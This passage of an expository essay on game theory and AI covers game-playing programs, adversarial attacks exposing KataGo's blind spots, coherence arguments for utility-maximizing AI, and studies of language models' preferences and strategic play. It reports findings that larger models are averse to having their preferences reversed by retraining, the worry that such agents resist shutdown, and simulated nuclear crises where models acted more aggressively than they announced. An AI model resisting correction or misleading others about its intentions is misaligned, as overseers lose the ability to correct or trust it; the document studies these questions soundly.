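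Another test gives a better reason for caution. The program's search normally stays close to the strategy it learned in training. When the researchers removed that restriction, its rating dropped to 1733, well below the 2095 it achieved with no search. The unrestricted search computed a best response to a slightly wrong model of the opponent, so it found moves that worked against that model and its quirks but failed against other opponents.

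Other recent results also favour learning from self-play. Attendees at the 2025 Stratego World Championship played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play an online strategy game with hidden information, using only the wins and losses from games against itself. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

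### Blind spots in a superhuman Go program

Equilibrium play is unbeatable on average only if it is exact, and these programs approximate it. Researchers measure the gap by a strategy's exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent could gain beyond what equilibrium play would allow. They can calculate it in small games such as Leduc hold'em, a form of poker with six cards and 936 distinguishable situations. *StratFormer* (2026) uses a strategy for this game with an exploitability of less than one millionth. In a game as large as Go or Stratego, the practical test is to look for an opponent who beats the program.

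In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. KataGo's strategy stayed fixed while the attacker found, by trial and error, positions that KataGo badly misjudged. Amateurs then learned to beat KataGo in the same way. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes such positions as ones that would lose to a relative newcomer but easily defeat a Go program. Later defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat the defended programs.

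Strength at Go can therefore be circular, as in rock paper scissors. KataGo beats the best people, newcomers can beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Brown and Sandholm had noticed something similar in the video games *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II*, where programs beat top players until people gained experience against them. They suggested that this might be because the training methods weren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

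The history of Stratego also shows that results depend heavily on whether people are looking for weaknesses. DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 online games in 2022, but its opponents didn't know that they were playing a program or that its strategy was fixed. At the World Championship the next year, it won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it. Niemeijer had the information and the incentive to find a weakness in Ataraxos, but he failed. However, 20 games is far fewer than an attacking program can play, so Ataraxos may have blind spots like KataGo's.

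### Chess without a queen

A player who gives odds at chess starts with some pieces missing. A program built to assume that its opponent plays perfectly has trouble choosing a move from this position, because every move loses against such an opponent.

Suppose a superhuman program has two moves available. The first loses slowly, to simple play that 95% of opponents would find. The second loses faster, but only to a reply that 30% of opponents would find, and the other 70% would lose. Both moves lose against a perfect opponent, so a program that assumes perfect play and prefers to lose slowly will choose the first. It then wins 5% of the time instead of 70%. To see that the second move is better, it needs to estimate which replies people will miss.

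Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project, has built programs that give odds to people on the chess site Lichess by starting with pieces missing. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the developers began with the project's ordinary neural networks and a setting called Contempt. Play worsened quickly as more pieces were removed. Without its bishops, the program seemed to play as though it still had them, and it neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence caused.

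The developers then trained networks specially for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that a dedicated network had replaced the ordinary ones in all four of its odds programs. One queen-odds network trained on data from a program that imitates human players, so it learned which positions people mishandle.

According to an article on Lichess, the odds programs avoid exchanging pieces even when this worsens their position, since exchanges make the opponent's extra queen easier to use. In one game, the program retreated a knight in a way that an equally strong opponent would probably have punished, but such moves often help the program later when it plays against people.

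The programs get strong results, especially in fast games. One gives up its queen for only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) reports that strong grandmasters such as Jeffery Xiong could beat it in blitz, but typical grandmasters could not.

Exploitation is so attractive here because the program has no good guaranteed result to lose. In rock-paper-scissors, a machine that tries to exploit someone risks scoring below the 0 it could guarantee itself. A chess program playing without its queen is guaranteed only a loss, so a failed trap leaves it no worse off. The same trap would be a serious mistake in an even game against a strong player.

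### When there is more than one equilibrium

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers, form alliances and write their orders in secret. Anton Bakhtin and colleagues found in 2021 that agents trained only against themselves did poorly among players that behaved like people. The agents had learned to play with partners and enemies that played as they did, so their poor results don't necessarily show that they planned badly.

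In Ann and Bob's coordination game, both get 1 from up-left or down-right and 0 otherwise. Two copies of a program might learn to coordinate on up-left. If one of them is then paired with a person who is used to down-right, it gets 0 every time, although it is still playing its part of an equilibrium. It couldn't work out which equilibrium the person expects by calculating more.

Bakhtin and colleagues later kept their agents' training close to the way people play Diplomacy. Cicero, a related system from Meta, finished among the top 10% of players in an online Diplomacy league, although Clubic reports that its creator described it as human-level, not superhuman. In odds chess, a program uses knowledge of human habits to beat people, but in Diplomacy it also needs that knowledge to cooperate with them.

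This is a reason to be careful with results from cooperative games. Ataraxos's methods also produced record scores in Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints and share a single score. In the two-player version, the programs averaged 24.65 out of 25. But in those games every player used the same networks and so gave and understood hints in the same way. The score doesn't measure how well the program would do with a human partner.

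Expecting a person to be perfectly rational can leave both players worse off even without a coordination problem. In the centipede game, this happens when a machine stops at once against a person who would have kept passing.

### What language models expect of people

The programs above each play one game or a small family of games. A language model can attempt almost any game someone describes to it, and it has to judge its opponents from the description. Julia Alekseenko, Dmitry Dagaev, Sofia Paklina and Petr Parshakov tested how well five popular models do this, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to the Bosnian newspaper Avaz, they repeated 16 published guessing-game experiments with the models in place of people. The target was half or two-thirds of the average guess, depending on the experiment.

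The researchers told the models that the other players were first-year economics students, people attending an academic conference, people with a particular style of thinking, or people who were angry or sad. The models adjusted sensibly, guessing close to 0 against game theorists, which is near what usually wins in such groups, and considerably higher against first-year students. But they often overestimated how rational their opponents would be, whether they were facing students or experienced academics.

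Even a player who reasons well can lose by making this kind of error. A guess of 0 would have lost in Nagel's first round, and a model can also lose with a higher guess if it overestimates the others' reasoning by just a step or two.

According to Avaz, the models also failed to identify the dominant strategy in the two-player game, which is to guess 0. With only two players, the lower guess always wins. If the guesses are 10 and 40, for example, two-thirds of the average is 16.7, which is closer to 10. A player who guesses 0 therefore wins or ties without having to predict the opponent's guess. So the models' mistake about people in the larger games was not simply that they expected others to reason as well as they did.

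Ryan Liu and colleagues had found a similar bias when they asked earlier models to predict how people choose between gambles. The predictions matched expected-value calculations more closely than people's real choices did. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may judge people better. A model can also know about human errors without using that knowledge when it plays, so asking it to describe how first-year students reason is a different test from asking it to beat them.

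### How much rationality to assume

A machine can take a position between treating a person as perfectly rational and expecting the worst. In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2023) proposes that a player should assume the opponent is rational with a stated probability and otherwise might do anything. He proved that such an equilibrium exists in every game with finitely many players and strategies, though computing one can be very hard.

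Suppose a machine can do a job alone, for a payoff of 0, or share it with a person. If she does her part carefully, which is also best for her, the machine gets 10. If she doesn't, it loses 90. A machine that assumed she was rational would share the job, and one that considered only its security level would work alone. If she is rational with probability r, and the machine assumes the worst outcome otherwise, its expected payoff from sharing is 10r − 90(1 − r), or 100r − 90. The machine should share the job only if r is above 0.9.

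In a two-player zero-sum game, a machine playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't need to estimate how rational its opponent is, because a rational opponent already does whatever is worst for the machine. Libratus could therefore do without such an estimate. The estimate is useful only if the machine is meant to win more than equilibrium play would earn.

Researchers have looked for ways to win more than equilibrium play does while keeping some of its safety. In *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe equilibrium play as too conservative against opponents of limited rationality, and best responses to an estimated model as too vulnerable to errors in the estimate. Their method searches for a strategy between the two during play. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) starts from approximate equilibria, since exact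 ones are infeasible to compute in large poker games.

A superhuman player would presumably have better estimates than these methods produce, and so could move further from equilibrium at the same risk. But it would have to keep revising them, because people learn too. In Nagel's experiment, a guess close to the target in the first round would have been far too high by the fourth, when the targets in the two-thirds groups had fallen to between about 2 and 11.

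## Would an advanced AI be a rational agent in the theory's sense?

Writers on superhuman machines often assume that such a machine would have consistent preferences and choose best responses, even though people don't. The usual argument is that inconsistent preferences lead to losses, so a capable machine would correct them. This is a good reason to expect an advanced AI to avoid simple, repeated losses, but a weaker reason to expect it to maximize expected utility. There are also calculations that no machine can complete, however advanced. In tests, language models have shown fairly consistent preferences in simple choices but erratic results on long tasks.

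### The money pump

Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with C. A trader gives it B for C plus $1, then A for B plus $1, then C for A plus $1. The machine now has C again but $3 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

To protect itself against cycles, the machine must set prices that never add up to more than zero around a loop. If it still pays $1 to go from C to B and $1 to go from B to A, it must demand at least $2 to go from A back to C. If it demands exactly $2, its prices fit a scale on which C is worth 0, B is worth 1 and A is worth 2, so it behaves as if it had a utility function.

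A similar argument applies to gambles. In one version of Allais's example, 66 of 100 tickets pay nothing. Ann starts with a gamble that pays $2,400 on each of the other 34, and she pays a cent to switch to one that pays $2,500 on 33 of them and nothing on the last. The organizer then draws a ticket and announces that it isn't one of the 66. Ann can now have $2,400 for certain or a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Like many people, she prefers certainty, so she pays another cent to switch back. She has now paid two cents to return to her original gamble. If one of the 66 had come up, she would have won nothing and lost one cent, so in either case she would have been better off never switching.

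In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system can avoid such losses only if it maximizes expected utility. Yudkowsky later made a similar argument in the essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. They inferred that sufficiently capable machines will come to maximize expected utility, because they will find and remove habits that waste resources. A machine can waste resources even without a clever trader exploiting it, for example by repeatedly moving its equipment from one site to a second, then to a third and back to the first. The inference matters to people concerned about AI risk because many of them think an expected-utility maximizer will acquire resources and resist being shut down.

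### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reviewed the theorems cited for this inference and found that none proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes the axioms and does not concern exploitation. The "Dutch book" results, about people who accept bets that are certain to lose, restrict only beliefs. The complete class theorem does connect maximizing expected utility with avoiding dominated policies, meaning those that another policy beats in some circumstances and matches in all others. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

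Completeness is the weakest assumption. It requires a player, given any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. Being able to choose doesn't guarantee this, because a player can lack a preference in two ways. Someone choosing between two pots of $10 is indifferent, and an extra dollar in either pot would make her prefer that pot. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may be unable to rank them, and adding a dollar to the egg may not help. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap.

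A person with a gap can still lose money. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She might exchange both for the album, since she doesn't prefer what she has, and then exchange the album for the egg alone, which leaves her a dollar poorer.

Her preferences don't force her to do this, however. Thornley proposes a rule: never choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. She turned down the egg with a dollar, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley shows that the rule never makes a player act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades are coming, and she can reason backwards from the last one. Nobody can pump her if she follows the rule under these conditions, even though no utility function represents her preferences.

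The rule does make her choices depend on her past. She must refuse to exchange the album for the egg, but someone with the same preferences who had never turned down the dollar could accept. An opponent who knew her preferences but not her history couldn't predict what she would do.

### What the defenders answer

One commenter on Thornley's essay offered a short theorem based on the loop of prices. It shows that a machine can't have cyclic preferences if it names a price for every swap and nobody can money-pump it. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that avoiding cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. The theorem also assumes completeness, because a machine that can name a price for every swap has no gaps in its preferences. The commenter agreed that no theorem derives expected utility from avoiding losses alone, but thought it unreasonable to expect an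 informal summary to mention every assumption.

In 2023, John Wentworth and David Lorell developed a stronger defence, arguing that gaps in preferences are themselves wasteful. Suppose a machine looks after two towns and has a preference only when a change helps one without harming the other. Tomorrow a coin toss will decide which of two changes is available. One gives North 10 and costs South 1, and the other does the reverse. The machine has no preference about either change, so it might refuse both. But if it decides today to accept whichever one comes up, each town can expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, so it prefers that plan to refusing both.

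The machine can follow the plan without forming a preference between the towns, so Thornley's point about its preferences still holds. But if it trades North's gains for South's losses at different rates in different decisions, it could usually rearrange those decisions to benefit both towns. The more of its decisions it plans together, the more it will act as if it had a single utility function. Thornley's argument is therefore more convincing for a machine that decides case by case than for one that plans everything in advance.

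Another objection, which the AI researcher Rohin Shah made in 2018, is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function if utility may depend on the whole history of the world. The machine that paid $300 to go in circles made no mistakes if the history in which it does exactly that has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. A robot that only twitches maximizes a function that rewards those twitches. The claim that an AI will maximize expected utility therefore predicts nothing until someone limits what the utility function can depend on.

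Defenders accept this and limit the argument to outcomes such as the money or equipment that the machine has at some later date. Going in circles then wastes resources, so the argument has content again. But defenders must also show that the machine would care about those outcomes. The commenter who debated Thornley thought there were plausible arguments that advanced AI will pursue goals, but did not count coherence arguments among them.

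### Thinking has a cost

A machine with perfectly consistent preferences still has to find its best response, and standard theory leaves out the computation this takes. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass developed a version of game theory in which each player chooses a program and loses utility for the computation it uses.

Suppose a machine can bet on whether a remote digit of pi is odd or even. It wins $10 if right and loses $10 if wrong, or it can take $1 and not bet. If working out the digit costs $12, the machine should take the $1, even though one of the two bets was sure to win. If the calculation costs only $2, it should calculate and bet. Both choices are rational once the cost is included, but an observer who ignored the cost would think that taking the $1 was a mistake.

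The computation a strategy requires can also change what happens in a game. Halpern and Pass considered a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players incur a small penalty for choosing at random instead of always making the same move. Whatever the opponent does, some single move does at least as well as any mixture before the penalty and better after it, so neither player randomizes. But if neither randomizes, at least one of them would gain by switching moves, so the game has no equilibrium.

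The effort of computing can help the players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, where backward induction leads both to confess in every round. If both instead play tit-for-tat, they get 3 a round, and either can do better only by confessing in the last round, which gains 1 but requires keeping count. If the effort of counting outweighs that gain, both do best to cooperate throughout. An advanced AI could count with almost no effort, so here greater ability would remove the reason to cooperate.

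Greater speed wouldn't make every calculation feasible. The form of poker that Libratus played has more decision points than any physical computer could examine one by one. An advanced AI would still have to decide what is worth thinking about, and calculating the value of every possible line of thought would use up the time it was trying to save.

### Modelling an equal

A machine might be able to fully simulate a much simpler opponent. Two equally capable machines can't fully simulate each other, because each simulation would have to include the other machine's simulation, and so on without end. Each machine would also need enough memory to hold a complete model of a machine as large as itself.

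The players could instead consider many possible opponents and learn from experience which one they face. Under Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem, this works if each player initially gives some probability to the other's actual strategy, a condition known as a "grain of truth". To meet it, the players need a set of possible strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that set.

Small sets often fail, as Nachbar's example of the biased coins showed. Expanding the set to every possible computer program also fails. To find a best response, a player would have to combine the predictions of all programs, including some that run forever without producing an answer, and no program can complete that calculation. A player who did complete it would not be a program, so an opponent who considered only programs would give that player's strategy zero probability.

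Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a solution in 2016. They gave every program access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Will this program output 1 with probability greater than 1/2?" The program in the question can use the oracle too, so it could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite. To avoid a contradiction, the oracle can answer at random when the true probability is exactly the one in the question. If it answers yes half the time, the contrary program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong. With the oracle's help, a player can compute best responses to beliefs about all programs that use the oracle, and these best responses also belong to that set of programs.

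No real machine can have a reflective oracle. If the oracle were an ordinary program, another program could calculate how likely the oracle was to answer yes when asked whether that program would output 1. It could output 1 if that probability was at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise, making the oracle wrong either way. Leike and his colleagues showed that a real program can approximate an oracle and eventually settle on its answers, but the program can't determine when it has settled. Two superhuman machines could still predict each other well in practice, because the theorem only rules out a general method for perfect prediction.

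### Copies and lost memories

Game theory usually treats a player as one decision-maker who remembers her earlier moves. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that software can break both assumptions, because people can copy it, run it in simulations and erase its memory.

Suppose a program plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy that makes the same choice as it does with probability a. Under evidential decision theory, the program treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's. Its expected payoffs are then the same as a person's against the machine that rewarded predicted cooperation, so it refuses to confess if a is above 0.8. Under causal decision theory, the program counts only what its choice would cause. Its choice doesn't affect the copy's, so it confesses. The program maximizes expected utility under both theories, but uses different probabilities. The four assumptions of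 game theory don't settle which probabilities it should use, because people almost never meet their own copies. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, which theory a program's behaviour is closer to can depend on how it was trained.

Memory loss raises a related problem. In one example, a car's AI takes control when the driver gets into serious trouble, and the car keeps no record of it. Half of all drivers are good and cause one emergency, and half are bad and cause two. When the AI takes control, it has to estimate the probability that the driver is good. One in three emergencies involves a good driver, which suggests 1/3. But every driver causes at least one emergency, so some philosophers argue that the AI has learned nothing about the driver and should still estimate 1/2.

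The probability the AI should assign to having a good driver depends on how it will use that probability. Suppose that handing back control early gains 3 in a good driver's one emergency and loses 2 in each of a bad driver's two. If both kinds of driver are equally common, an AI that always hands back control early averages −0.5 per period of ownership, so it shouldn't do it. An AI that uses 1/3 and counts only the present emergency also expects a loss, since 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 2 is negative. An AI that uses 1/2 makes the right decision if it remembers that it will do the same in both of a bad driver's emergencies. If it counts only the present one, it expects to gain 0.5 and wrongly hands back control.

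A program that might be in a simulation can have a reason to be honest. In the trust game, player 1 can give player 2 $10, which triples to $30 on the way, and player 2 can then return some of it. In the standard analysis, player 2 returns nothing, so player 1 gives nothing. Suppose instead that player 1 first simulates player 2 and pays only if the simulation returns $15. Player 2 can't tell whether it is in the simulation, so it will do the same thing in both cases. The real player 2 therefore ends up with $15 if it is disposed to return $15, and with nothing if it is disposed to keep everything, because player 1 then never pays.

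It is also unclear how many players a thousand copies of an AI make. They are a thousand players, possibly with conflicting interests, if each copy wants only its own task to succeed, but they are more like a team if they all want the same outcome. Even a team of copies can have trouble coordinating. For example, if two identical programs with the same information must each repair a different one of two files, both will choose the same file unless something distinguishes them, such as a serial number or a coin toss.

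### When training changes the payoffs

A developer can also change a model's preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer questions about its preferences as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. This raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%.

Game theory can treat retraining as an earlier move by another player. Before a game of Chicken, for example, a developer could make a machine care so little about crashing that it would always drive on, and let everyone know. The developer would then be the leader, and the machine would be the strategy the developer committed to.

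A machine that foresees retraining may have preferences about it. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with futures in which their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. The researchers stressed that this didn't show models actively resisting change. But if a later model acted on such an aversion, its developers couldn't rely on its behaviour before retraining to show what it wanted.

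Language models can also take on different roles without retraining. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends keeping a model in one role throughout a consistency test, because it isn't clear that its answers in different roles should agree. Andrews also cites a 2025 finding by Wen that models made markedly less consistent choices when told to act as, for example, a biotechnology expert or an economist. A person playing against such a model would need to know which model it was and which role it had been given.

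### Testing for consistent preferences

No finite test can cover every choice a model might make, but exact tests can show whether a given set of choices fits some utility function. Suppose a model has $10 a day to spend on fruit. On Monday apples cost $1 and pears $2, and it buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and it buys 4 apples and 2 pears. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $8. Monday's choice implies that the model prefers Monday's basket, and Tuesday's choice implies the opposite, so no utility function that assigns higher utility to more fruit fits both choices.

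Economists measure such failures with an efficiency index, which is 1 for consistent choices and 0.8 here, because each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget. Andrews reports that in a 2023 study GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997, better than people in similar experiments. The test was easy, though, because it had only two goods and a limited number of budgets. Andrews also emphasizes that a model can pass every such test and still have terrible goals, since the tests don't restrict which utility function it has.

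Mazeika and colleagues tested a much wider range of preferences. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put each question to a model 20 times, with the options in each order half the time. Asking about every pair would have meant 124,750 comparisons, so they selected about 9,000 informative ones. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the formula

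P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

matched the answers as closely as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so if the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should prefer x about 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences in pairs of outcomes left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The fit was generally better for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the money pump. More capable models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires.

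The results for stated preferences are strong, but models didn't always act on those preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest measured utility just over 60% of the time. Some of the more alarming preferences may have come from snap answers. The original paper reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika later said exchange rates came much closer to one for one when models could reason first.

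A good fit also doesn't show that preferences are complete, because the formula can fit the gaps that Thornley described. Suppose a model nearly always prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but chooses at random between either of these and the album. The formula fits this pattern well if the album's utility has a very large variance. With average utilities of 0.1, 0 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.03, 0.03 and 5, it gives 99% for the first comparison and about 50% for the other two.

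Later results are more mixed. Andrews considers the strength of Mazeika's result contested and describes stress tests by Ajayi and colleagues (2026) that found substantial inconsistency. Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the expected-utility axioms, though far fewer when models did more reasoning. A model can also have consistent preferences and reasonable beliefs but fail to choose the best response to those beliefs, which matters at least as much in a game as inconsistent preferences do. Research by Yamin and others found an example of this failure. According to Andrews, it showed that models' stated probabilities didn't fully account for their decisions. In a later paper, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then work out which costs would best explain its choice.

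### Random and systematic mistakes

Even perfectly consistent preferences wouldn't tell an opponent how well a model will play. It also matters whether the model makes the same mistakes each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The share of the model's error that comes from variance is called "error-incoherence".

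Suppose two models write code that has to pass a set of tests, and each passes half of them on average. The first always fails the same half, so none of its error is variance and its error-incoherence is 0%. The second has a 50% chance of passing each test on each attempt. Its error is also 0.5, but half of that is variance, so its error-incoherence is 50%. The second model is unreliable, while the first might be pursuing the wrong goal or might just lack a skill.

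Hägele and colleagues applied this method to 2025 models including Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They used science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

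Greater capability did not reliably fix this. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their remaining mistakes were more systematic than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be less systematic on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

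With o4-mini, averaging several attempts reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts but left bias unchanged. For the unreliable programmer, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.25 to about 0.06 and the error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. But a machine can't average four attempts at an action it can't undo, such as sending a payment or swerving in Chicken.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail through something like an industrial accident than through steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, quantal response, in which players usually choose good options but sometimes make random errors, would describe such systems better than perfect best response. Their conclusion goes beyond their evidence, however, because nearly all their measurements came from tasks with a known right answer, and they believe the training goals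 for those tasks were sound. They warn that if developers train a highly capable model towards the wrong goal, its random errors may shrink while its systematic ones remain. Its opponents would then face a consistent, competent player with payoffs its developers never intended.

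## How do current AI systems play against people and against each other?

Large language models (LLMs) can already out-bargain weaker models and out-argue people, but they don't play like the rational agents in game theory. Some have predicted an opponent's moves correctly and then failed to act on the prediction. Others have expected an opponent to show restraint because it had done so before, even though its incentives had changed. People also misjudge the models. Experiments on persuasion raise a further problem, because standard game theory assumes that one player's words can't change what another player wants.

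### People guessing against language models

Models tend to overestimate how rationally people will play, and people seem to make the same mistake about models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the two-thirds guessing game in groups of three for a prize of £3. They first played against one another and later against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2.

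The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. Three students guessed 0 against people, and 11 did so against the models. Six of those 11 said the models could reason their way to 0. Another four expected the models to cooperate, so that all three players would share the prize.

Both models guessed 50. ChatGPT justified its guess as a common strategy called the "centipede game", which is a different game. The students who guessed 0 had badly overestimated their opponents, but they still won, as they would have with any guess below 50. If one player guesses 0 and the other two guess 50, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

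The order of the games may explain part of the difference, because the students always played against people first and could have understood the game better by the time they faced the models. In one of the four sessions, the matching game against people was the first game they played. Without that session, the difference in average guesses falls to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. Guesses of 0 still rise from 5.6% to 16.7%, but the evidence for that rise is only marginal.

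Much newer models have replaced both of these, so their guesses of 50 are only of historical interest. The students' expectations matter more, because a machine's reputation for rationality can change how people play even if the reputation is undeserved. An economist who used the students' guesses against people to predict their guesses against machines would have predicted numbers that were too high.

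### Repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now obsolete, played one another in 1,224 games of ten rounds each. Each player had two moves in every game, labelled F and J so that the names gave no hints. The models did well in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, which reward self-interest, and worse in games that required coordination.

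In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 also faced a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving, but it was also the best response, because the program would have cooperated whatever GPT-4 did. When they told GPT-4 the program's plan in advance, it defected in all ten rounds. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3. Against tit-for-tat, never cooperating again after a defection would earn GPT-4 2 a round instead of 3, using the robbers' payoffs.

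In the coordination game, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. People who play it repeatedly often take turns getting their preference. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a program that alternated this way, even though it could predict the program's moves. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to state its prediction before choosing. GPT-4's predictions were therefore good enough, but it didn't reliably choose the best response to them.

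Later models differ from one another too. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros of nearly 32,000 decisions in Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them. Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly. Someone who learned to play against one of these models could do badly against another.

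### Simulated nuclear crises

In Payne's main experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model forecast the other's next action, announced its own intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

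Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored all-out war as 1,000 and the first use of battlefield nuclear weapons as 450, but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell this had happened.

Overall, the models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

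| | Actions that matched announcements | Average forecast error | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | 85 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | 97 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 149 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

When Claude chose mild actions, they matched its announcements 84% of the time, but its more serious actions usually went further than it had announced. This resembles the machine that repays small loans until Ann trusts it with a large one. Claude's opponents had access to the record of its past behaviour but failed to adjust.

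The models' forecasts were fairly accurate until a deadline changed an opponent's incentives. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the last turn, and an accident turned it into all-out war. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack. In another game, Claude was well ahead with the deadline close and expected a nuclear demonstration, which scores 250. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike, which scores 850, and won.

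A reputation for restraint is worth protecting only while turns remain in which to use it, so a forecaster who reasoned backwards from the deadline would have relied less on GPT-5.2's record as the end approached. In one game, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that GPT-5.2's earlier bluffs were hiding a real strike, but Gemini still forecast something milder.

It is harder to judge whether GPT-5.2 played badly in games without a deadline. Payne suspects that its training had taught it to avoid escalation, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. If it did prefer peace to victory, losing without escalating may have been its best response, since the simulation's rules determine the winner but not the model's preferences.

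These results are a poor guide to a real crisis. No people took part, the states were fictional, and the games needed a winner. Payne built each deadline into a particular scenario, so he couldn't fully separate its effect from the rest of the story. GPT-5.2's record without a deadline rests on only four games. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of the bravado may have been role-playing. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, notes that the models showed little horror at all-out nuclear war even though they had been reminded of the devastation. But the models had nothing to lose in a fictional war. All three companies have since released newer models.

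### When one negotiator is stronger

Bargaining experiments measure more directly what a stronger player gains. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle over cars, electronics and houses in simulated sales. They gave both sides the retail price but gave only the seller the wholesale cost. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models as weak ones, and compared prices in 39 cases where every pairing had reached a deal.

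When a weak model sold to DeepSeek-R1, it got a price 9.5% lower on average than DeepSeek-R1 got from a copy of itself. A weak buyer paid about 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 would have. The loss of profit would be larger in percentage terms, since profit is only part of the sale price.

Some of the weak models' losses came from plain mistakes that took little skill to exploit. As a buyer, the smaller of the two Qwen models exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers told the seller how much they could spend and then accepted a price above the retail price. Newer models have replaced all of these models, and Zhu and colleagues point out that results can depend heavily on the instructions a model receives.

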